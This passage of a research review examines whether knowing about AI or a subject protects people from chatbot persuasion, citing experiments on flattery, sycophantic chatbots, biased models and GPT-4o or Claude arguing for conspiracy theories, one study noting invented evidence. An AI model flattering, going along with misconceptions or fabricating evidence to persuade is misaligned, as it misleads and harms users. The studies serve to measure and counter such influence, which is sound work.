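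In the other, more practical lesson, students analysed case studies, learned about tactics such as an assistant praising people to keep them talking, and planned how to respond. Their confidence that they could recognise attempts to influence them rose from 3.00 to 3.44, but they became no more confident that they could avoid the influence.

The study had no comparison group, so some of these changes could have come from answering the same questions twice within half an hour. It also can't show whether either lesson made the students harder to persuade, because no assistant tried to persuade them.

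The students' results show why self-ratings are a poor substitute for a persuasion test. Their scores on a scale of "AI persuasion literacy", which includes questions about recognising and avoiding influence, fell after the lesson on why machines seem human. Markus and colleagues suggest that students may have had an "aha" moment when they realised how much influence assistants can have. If so, the lower score could be the more accurate one. Feeling vulnerable might also give people a reason to be careful, or it might lead them to conclude that resistance is pointless.

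### From the lesson to later use

Fan and colleagues tested everyone in a single session, but in everyday life people rarely talk to a persuasive chatbot minutes after a lesson on AI. The researchers call for longer studies to see whether the effect lasts.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop two days before testing them. The workshop covered how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. The pupils then practised judging answers and improving prompts on subjects that were not in the test.

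Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at telling when the chatbot's answers were right, and scored modestly higher on the problems.

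So pupils can remember what they learn about a chatbot for at least two days and use it without a reminder. Lessons would need to have this effect, among others, to protect people from persuasion. But the school's timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been keener. The workshop also combined an explanation of how models work with practice in using them, so, as with LLMimic, it is unclear which part helped.

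Neither pupils' answers about AI nor their ratings of how well they monitor their own thinking reliably predicted how they handled the chatbot. Self-reports were also a poor guide to behavior in the LLMimic experiment.

Some lessons might protect people by changing when they turn to a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, a set of images on the same subject, or neither. The analysis covered 592 people. Those who saw the animation rated their intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems at 2.4 out of 5, and those who saw the images at 2.7, compared with 3.1 for people who saw neither. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions didn't change. If people act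 on these intentions, a chatbot will have fewer chances to mislead them about serious illness, even if they are no better at resisting it when they do use it.

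## Are people who know more about AI harder to sway?

So far, comparisons between people who know more about AI and people who know less have not consistently shown that knowing about AI makes people harder to persuade. These comparisons rely on what people already know, so they can include experts such as machine-learning researchers, whose knowledge no short lesson could provide. There is better evidence that knowing the subject under discussion helps people resist persuasion.

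### Why this evidence is weaker

People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in age, education, chatbot use and trust in AI. Trust is a particular problem. Orchinik and Rand cite two earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by talking to it. If those people had also read more about AI's failings, their knowledge would seem to protect them even if it had no effect.

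A habit of thinking hard could mislead researchers in the same way. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were best able to resist persuasion. Such people may also be more likely to read about language models.

Most of these studies also ask people to rate their own knowledge. These ratings didn't predict who gave in to the chatbot in Fan and colleagues' experiment, or how pupils handled one in Clerc and colleagues' workshop study. But inaccurate ratings can hide a real benefit of knowledge. Suppose actual knowledge has a correlation of 0.3 with both resistance to persuasion and self-rated knowledge. If the ratings relate to resistance only through actual knowledge, their correlation with resistance will be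 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Researchers would need about 970 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, and Fan and colleagues had 274.

So Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery worked regardless of familiarity with AI is weak evidence about whether knowledge protects people. Gallegos and colleagues' study is even weaker evidence, because it found that experience with AI made no difference to the effect of a label and did not test whether experience changed the effect of the message.

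### Spotting a biased chatbot

An early study found hints that knowing about AI protects people from persuasion, but no sign that noticing a chatbot's bias does. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans use a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants asked it about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, and gave their opinions before and after. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

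The biased chatbots generally moved people toward the bias, even when it went against their own party's position. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

Afterwards, 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans said they knew more about AI than the general population. Fisher and colleagues report that AI knowledge significantly reduced the chatbots' influence on Democrats' opinions about topics that conservatives usually support (p = .01). Two of the eight budget comparisons gave weaker evidence, with p-values of .08 and .09. Across all 12 comparisons, including four on opinions, three had p-values below .10, when chance alone would produce about one.

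Even the clearest of these results may not show protection. Fisher and colleagues describe adding AI knowledge to their analysis as a control variable. The resulting figure would show whether people who knew more moved in a liberal or conservative direction overall, whichever chatbot they had used. The negative figure for Democrats would then mean a shift towards liberal positions, which is resistance if the chatbot was conservative but compliance if it was liberal. Testing for protection requires a separate term for whether biased chatbots moved knowledgeable people less. Fisher and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating, but suggest that AI education may be a more robust remedy than relying only on changes to the models.

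They also asked people whether the chatbot had been biased. Of those who had used a biased one, 54% said yes, and the chatbot seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who said no.

The researchers asked about bias only after the conversation, which could have shaped the answers, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that noticing a chatbot's bias doesn't help. People the chatbot had persuaded might remember it as fair, which would make noticing bias look protective even if it wasn't. But a chatbot that pushed its side harder might be both more persuasive and more obviously biased, which would hide a real benefit of noticing. Some people may not have considered bias until the researchers asked, after they had already given their opinions. Others may have guessed, with a 50% chance of being right.

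Orchinik and Rand avoided these problems by warning randomly chosen people beforehand, and their warning did reduce persuasion.

### Knowledge and experience of AI

Knowing about AI may not have the same effect as having used it a lot. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, asked 813 people in China to rate their knowledge of AI, their experience of using it and their trust in scientists. The participants then discussed their concerns about genetically modified food with a chatbot running on DeepSeek-V3. Their average attitude to the food improved from 3.77 to 4.62 on a 7-point scale.

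Among the 556 people with the more negative view of the food's risks, those who said they knew more about AI changed their minds more. Each extra point of knowledge on a 7-point scale was associated with 0.17 points more improvement (p = .042), and each extra point of experience with 0.22 points less. Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI in the abstract makes people more willing to trust it, while using it shows them where it fails.

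If so, a lecture on how language models work could make people easier to persuade, and practice would protect them better. But the study's figures suggest a more ordinary explanation. The table shows how one extra point on each scale related to people's attitude before the conversation and to how much that attitude improved afterwards.

| | AI knowledge | AI experience | Trust in science |
|---|---|---|---|
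| **Everyone** | | | |
| Starting attitude | −0.22 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Improvement | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| **More negative view of risks** | | | |
| Starting attitude | −0.52 | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Improvement | +0.17 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| **More positive view of risks** | | | |
| Starting attitude | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Improvement | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

The two numbers have opposite signs in all nine pairs, so whatever went with a better opinion of the food at the start went with a smaller improvement, and whatever went with a worse opinion went with a larger one. People who start low have more room to rise, and the chance drift that may have inflated Orchinik and Rand's figures would also push low answers up. So AI knowledge may have gone with larger changes only because, in this group, it also went with lower starting attitudes. Among people with a more positive view of the risks,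 those who claimed more knowledge started higher and, if anything, changed less.

The study had no group that discussed something else with the chatbot, so it can't separate this drift from persuasion. AI knowledge also had no significant effect in the sample as a whole (p = .43). The abstract also lists trust in science as reducing persuasion in people with negative views of the risks, but its effect in that group was close to zero (p = .54). Trust had a significant effect only in the full sample and among people with more positive views.

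### Confidence and awe

AI knowledge could also matter indirectly, by changing how far people trust their own judgment or how often they turn to a chatbot.

Requarth's claim that AI literacy makes people worse at monitoring themselves is based on *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 246 Americans answered 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, consulting GPT-4o at least once on each. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more.

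The link between self-rated understanding of AI and overestimation is weak, with a correlation of 0.21. Someone whose self-rated understanding was one standard deviation above average would overestimate their score by about 0.8 of a question more than the average person. The other two parts of the literacy scale, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, had no significant link with overestimation. People filled in the scale after the problems, so those who believed they had done well with ChatGPT may have rated their understanding of AI more highly.

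Still, the people who claimed technical understanding didn't score any better, and they were no better at judging which of their answers were right. Such overconfidence could make people check a chatbot's answers less, but the study didn't test persuasion.

*Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) avoids the problem of self-ratings by defining literacy as objective knowledge about AI. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, the opposite of what most people expect. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, which accounted for their greater interest. Tully and colleagues advise companies that demystifying AI may make it less appealing.

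Being less inclined to use AI could protect knowledgeable people in the same way as the Australian animation about health questions, by giving chatbots fewer chances to influence them. Awe might also make people defer to a chatbot's arguments, in which case explaining how it works could help by removing the awe. But Tully and colleagues studied how inclined people are to use AI, not how easily it persuades them.

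### What people learn from using AI

Frequent users might learn from experience when to doubt a chatbot, but this seems to depend on whether they find out about its mistakes.

*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) used a quiz based on the television show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* to test how people respond to false hints. Players could ask for hints that Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, had written in advance. They knew that some hints would be misleading, but they followed 33% of the misleading ones. Players who saw a hint after picking the right answer switched to a wrong one in about 17% of cases.

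Players who had seen a higher share of truthful hints were more willing to follow the next one and worse at rejecting misleading ones. This suggests that a good record makes people less careful, but the design of the game could also explain the result. When a player answered without asking for help, the game sometimes displayed a hint for a different answer, which had to be wrong if the player was right. Players with good general knowledge would therefore have seen more misleading hints and also found them easier to reject, even if they had learned nothing from earlier ones.

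Jones and colleagues ran a cleaner test by randomly assigning how reliable each person's assistant would be. In one of their experiments, 420 psychology students discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, or just read its answer. On the first four questions, each student's assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. It then argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of, with an average confidence of 95%.

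Among students who learned the correct answer after each question, the assistant persuaded them on the last question 67% of the time if it had been right on the earlier ones, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Among students who never learned the correct answers, it persuaded them 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong, which wasn't a significant difference.

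A programmer gets this kind of feedback when a chatbot's code crashes. The woman with the café plan won't get it for months, and someone who asks whether she treated a friend fairly may never get it. Years of using chatbots could therefore teach people to be careful with code and arithmetic but leave them open to flattery. When an assistant is usually right, feedback also makes people more likely to believe its mistakes, as happened with the students whose assistant had been right four times.

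### People who work on AI

No published experiment appears to have measured how far language models can persuade AI researchers or professional programmers, compared with other people. The closest is the quiz that Wilczyński and colleagues ran at two events in Poland. People played 48 games at a machine-learning conference, and high school students played most of the other 266 at a mathematics open day.

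The conference attendees were not significantly more or less likely to follow hints or to reject misleading ones. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that specialists are safer, but it isn't strong. Players followed 33% of misleading hints overall, and the margin of error for rejecting them would be at least 6 percentage points even if every answer had been independent of the others. The analysis also adjusted for age and education, which is difficult when one group is mostly schoolchildren and the other is people at a scientific conference. Wilczyński and colleagues inferred expertise from attendance rather than testing anyone's knowledge of AI.

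The quiz also gave specialists little chance to use what they knew about AI. Everyone had heard that hints could mislead, and knowing how a model learns to predict text doesn't help anyone remember a fact such as the capital of Mongolia. The hints were short texts that participants couldn't reply to, so the quiz can't show how specialists would fare in a conversation.

Machine-learning researchers do act on advice they know comes from a model. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 commented on researchers' reviews of each other's papers. The comments asked reviewers to be more specific or polite, or pointed to parts of the paper that might answer their questions. Reviewers knew that a language model had written the comments. They revised 26.6%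 of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of reviews in a randomly chosen control group.

Other researchers, who didn't know which version was which, judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Many of the reviewers were therefore probably right to take the advice, and their openness to it doesn't show that they are easy to mislead. The control group got no comments, and a human editor's comments might have prompted just as many revisions. The experiment also included no reviewers from outside the field, so it can't show whether machine-learning researchers are more or less receptive than other scientists.

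In the best-known case involving a specialist, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly in 2022 that LaMDA, a language model he had been testing, was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. His case shows that working on language models does not make a person immune to such beliefs about them.

Lemoine's case doesn't show how often engineers come to believe that a language model is sentient, because people heard about him only because his conclusion was unusual. Nor does it show whether he would have been more or less convinced if he had known less about the technology. LaMDA's replies may have changed his mind, or they may have fitted views he already had, since he said that his opinion rested on his religious beliefs. He could also have understood LaMDA's training fully and still reached his conclusion, because whether a model could be sentient depends partly on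 disputed questions about the mind.

### Knowing the subject

People who know a subject can check a chatbot's reply against what they already know. Most of the evidence that this helps comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors advice that is plainly wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

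The most experienced group's accuracy therefore dropped about 39% less than the least experienced group's (1 − 36.8/59.9), though they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often. However, a suggested rating is much simpler than a conversation. A chatbot could also give reasons, which might make its errors easier for an expert to spot or its answers harder to dismiss.

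People who don't know a subject well can struggle even to notice that a chatbot is agreeing with their mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who had studied some machine learning to fix two faulty prediction programs. The students worked on one with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

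Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. They followed unhelpful advice for 47% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of their time with the corrective one. Yet 17 of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. Several thought any difference came from how they had phrased their questions. One student said that chatbots' mistakes are easy to spot for people who know the field, but reported being unable to tell in this task.

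The contrast is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because a separate model with access to the planted faults gave both chatbots a description of what each student had misunderstood. Still, these students knew more than most people about how computers learn from data. That knowledge was too basic for them to see that their diagnosis was wrong, and it evidently didn't lead most of them to ask why the chatbot kept agreeing.

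Students who used chatbots more may have fared better. The sycophantic chatbot lowered the confidence-weighted accuracy of students' beliefs about the task by 21.6 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but the drop was 17.2 points smaller among students with heavier chatbot use. That would be about 80% protection, but the sample was only 24 and the estimate is only about two standard errors from zero. The analysis also had no separate term for chatbot use, so if heavy users learned more from any chatbot, some of that would look like resistance to sycophancy. Heavy users were no better at noticing the sycophancy, and neither were students who knew the subject better. Bo and colleagues had no experts for comparison, so they can't say how much real expertise would have helped.

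Wrong advice can mislead even doctors who know about both medicine and language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

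The physicians who got the flawed recommendations scored 14 points lower out of 100 (interval 8.3 to 19.7), after statistical adjustment. That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on average in the cases where they appeared. But every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have lost more.

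A later trial suggests that the course lacked a way to help physicians work out which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the ratings of three other language models. These physicians did significantly better than the others, although both groups had learned that language models make mistakes.

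## Do informed people judge better, or only resist more?

A chatbot can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them, so if knowing how language models work makes people equally resistant to all its arguments, they could end up no better informed. Similarly, a physician who ignored everything ChatGPT recommended would avoid its errors but lose its sound advice.

Discernment means moving towards good arguments and away from bad ones, while general resistance means moving less in response to any argument. Suppose a chatbot moves uninformed people 10 points towards any claim it argues for, true or false. Two groups take different lessons, and afterwards both move only 5 points towards false claims. The discerning group still moves 10 points towards true claims, but the resistant group moves only 5. In an experiment that used only false claims, both lessons would appear to give 50% protection.

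The last two columns of the table show how far an average conversation moves each group towards the truth.

| | Towards a false claim | Towards a true claim | Net, if 80% of claims are true | Net, if 30% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 10 | 10 | +6 | −4 |
| Discerning | 5 | 10 | +7 | −0.5 |
| Resistant | 5 | 5 | +3 | −2 |

General resistance halves the chatbot's effect on people's beliefs, whether that effect is good or bad. If most of what the chatbot argues for is true, the resistant group ends up with less accurate beliefs than people who never had a lesson on how language models work.

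### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that a model can persuade people of something true is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, for about eight minutes in total. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

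In the first experiment, people who discussed their theory lowered their belief in it by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than the control group did (interval 13.8 to 19.7), and 27.4% of them dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The effect showed no sign of fading after two months. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their beliefs moved by about 6 points.

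Those figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. In 2026, Phelan warned readers of *Science* in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and still show a drop of about 20% that lasts two months. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

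The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans, in which GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against a theory the participant was unsure about. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose 11.9 points and fell 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant for either version.

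In the first experiment, the model moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. But people rated it as equally unbiased in both cases, so its manner evidently didn't help them tell whether it was misleading or correcting them. A lesson that halved GPT-4o's effect in both directions would prevent about 6 points of misplaced belief, but also about 6 points of correction.

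People's trust in AI seems to affect how much it persuades them in general. In the later version of the 2026 paper, which added a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent users changed theirs less. In the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more also gave up more of their conspiracy belief. Nobody assigned trust at random, so it may not be the cause. If it is, a lesson that only lowers trust will weaken sound corrections along with misleading arguments.

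### What a correction can do

After a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told people that the model might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start.

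Costello and colleagues say the correction more than undid the damage, and people did end up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But belief fell further, by 12 or 13 points, among people who had heard only the case against their theory, so the misleading conversation may still have had some effect after the correction. The comparison is rough, since the correction addressed particular false claims rather than making the whole case against the theory, and the researchers measured belief immediately afterwards.

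In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against the theory also got a correction, which preserved the effect of that conversation. The correction therefore removed the influence of misleading arguments but not of sound ones. However, the model giving the correction could read the first model's secret instructions and check its claims one by one, advantages that a user who knows how language models are trained doesn't have.

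Changing the model's instructions also reduced persuasion mainly in one direction. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against one. These effects were about 62% and 15% smaller, respectively, than in the second experiment, though the 15% reduction could easily be chance. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

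Whether general resistance helps or harms people therefore depends on the chatbot. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told newer models to promote the theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its supporting claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. Resistance would have helped people talking to Claude and harmed people talking to GPT-5.2.

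### Spotting manipulation and judging truth

Researchers on inoculation have argued for years about whether it makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. They separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. If H is the share of false headlines that someone rejects and F is the share of true ones she rejects, her ability to discriminate is

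d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. Suppose that before a lesson she rejects 60% of false headlines and 20% of true ones, and that afterwards she rejects 75% and 35%. She catches more false headlines, but d′ is about 1.1 both times. The lesson has changed only her bias, meaning her readiness to call any headline false.

Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two studies in which inoculation made people more skeptical but no better at telling reliable information from unreliable information. Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in total. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news,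 without making them more skeptical of news in general. As Stafford points out, the experiments were the supporters' own, so the analysis is strong evidence about their materials but weaker evidence about anybody else's.

Recognising unreliable news differs somewhat from recognising false news. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The headlines were based on real news stories, some true and some false, and only some of the headlines used emotional manipulation. A video about emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. Pairing the video with a prompt to think about accuracy did make people better at judging truth, because they believed more of the true headlines.

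These two papers can both be right, and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky worked on both. Learning to spot a technique helps people judge truth only if false messages use the technique more than true ones do. Suppose a reader sees 50 true and 50 false headlines, rejects every emotive one and accepts the rest. If 30 of the false headlines and 15 of the true ones are emotive, she judges 65 of the 100 correctly. If 25 of each are emotive, she judges 50 correctly, which is no better than chance, even though she has spotted every case of manipulation.

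Effects also differ between lessons. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) reports tests of six inoculation videos, all of which helped people detect the content they warned about. Only the videos about polarisation (in the paper's first experiment) and straw man arguments improved discernment. A video about moving the goalposts seemed to make people distrust sound arguments as well as fallacious ones.

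Getting better at spotting manipulation also doesn't always change what people do. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports that Instagram users who saw a 19-second advertisement were 21 percentage points better than other users at identifying manipulation in a headline, and that the effect lasted five months. But *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports that inoculation reduced engagement with emotionally manipulative posts only when the researchers filled the feed with invented posts that all used emotional manipulation, and made no difference when they used real tweets.

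In the experiment with the barking cartoon dog, too, people did not resist manipulation more when they noticed it more often. They flagged 14% of the replies in which the chatbot pretended to be human and 4% of the flattering ones, but accepted its suggestions about equally often with both. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more of the manipulation but gave in just as often.

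Flattery is especially easy to misread once someone has spotted it. Automatic praise isn't evidence that a plan is good or bad, so the woman with the café plan should return to the confidence she had before she read the reply. She would be making a new mistake if she took the flattery as a sign that her plan is bad.

### Do lessons about AI improve discernment?

The experiments on AI knowledge provide little evidence on whether informed people judge better or only resist more, because few of them included both good and bad advice. Orchinik and Rand's warning made people change their views less on political questions, but the experiments didn't test persuasion that would have benefited them. In Ballot and colleagues' study, the chatbot was trying to correct a false belief about COVID, so the AI label weakened a beneficial effect.

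LLMimic, the game about training, seems to have reduced persuasion whether or not the request was worthy. It lowered the odds of giving to charity about as much as the odds of handing money to a manipulative chatbot. If players had learned to tell worthy requests from suspicious ones, the reduction should have been clearly larger for the manipulative chatbot, though both estimates are too imprecise to rule that out. In the hotel scenario, players found the chatbot more persuasive but followed it less often, which may be a sign of something better than blanket refusal.

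The Estonian maths lesson is the clearest case of added suspicion. Pupils who hadn't taken the lesson accepted ChatGPT's correct answers 25 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. The gap was only 14.5 points among pupils who had taken it, mainly because they rejected more correct answers. With only 36 pupils, the difference could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that the lesson made pupils more discerning. Pupils from the French workshop did judge the chatbot's answers more accurately, but they had also practised doing so, and they weren't randomly assigned to the workshop.

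The conspiracy experiments would make a good test of discernment. Researchers could teach half the participants how language models are trained, then have GPT-4o argue for or against a theory that each person is unsure about. If the lesson made people more resistant in general, both kinds of argument would change beliefs less, whereas if it made them more discerning, the main change would be that arguments for the theory persuaded them less. Based on how much belief changes varied in the first of those experiments, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the lesson's effect if it halved the influence of arguments for the theory and left the influence of arguments against it unchanged.

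### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did test good and bad advice together, but without giving participants a lesson. They had 888 people take a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and paid bonuses to the most accurate. 180 people worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and 91% of those paired with Claude recognised it as AI.

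People working alone got 70.2% of answers right. With Claude, they got 82.4% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed scores less, to 78.0% and 62.4%. Claude's advantage over human persuaders may not hold elsewhere. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people.

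Claude's good advice raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its bad advice lowered it by 15.1, not a significant difference in size. But people working alone already got 70.2% right, so they had less room to improve than to get worse. Good advice corrected about 41% of the answers people would have got wrong alone (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while bad advice spoiled about 22% of those they would have got right (15.1 ÷ 70.2). People were therefore harder to talk out of a right answer than a wrong one, probably because they knew some of the answers. Even so, people whose partner was Claude averaged about 69% across both kinds of advice, no better than people who worked alone.

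Claude's influence also declined during the quiz. On the first question, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, and this lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they saw that the AI was unreliable. But they don't mention giving people the correct answers during the quiz, so people could have caught Claude's errors only on questions they already knew something about. People may also have tired of Claude's messages, which were more than twice as long as the human ones.

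The decline also doesn't show that people were learning to tell Claude's good advice from its bad, because the figure counts both kinds together. If people had cut back equally on following each kind, they would have lost as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as they saved by rejecting bad advice.

Clear feedback has a much stronger effect. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who learned the correct answer after each question were far less likely to believe an assistant that had been wrong than one that had been right. But on the last question the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, so we can't tell whether these students would have rejected a correct argument too. They might well have, because people who see a run of errors learn to distrust the source, but not to recognise which of its arguments are bad.

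Feedback can still teach a user a chatbot's error rate, which an explanation of training can't. Suppose she is 70% sure of her answer to a question with two options, and the chatbot, whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, picks the other one. If she knows it is right 80% of the time on such questions, the odds that she is right fall from 7:3 to (7 × 0.2):(3 × 0.8), a probability of about 37%, and she should switch. If it is right only half the time, she should stay at 70%. She would need to check many answers to learn the rate, because a chatbot that got eight out of ten right could have a true accuracy from about 44 to 97%.

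Understanding how a chatbot works can help a user recognize when its measured accuracy no longer applies. If she measured it by asking neutral questions, it won't hold once she tells a sycophantic chatbot what she thinks. She should then give its agreement less weight than before, and its disagreement more. The same knowledge should keep her from assuming that a chatbot that answers 80% of trivia questions correctly is equally reliable when it praises her café plan.
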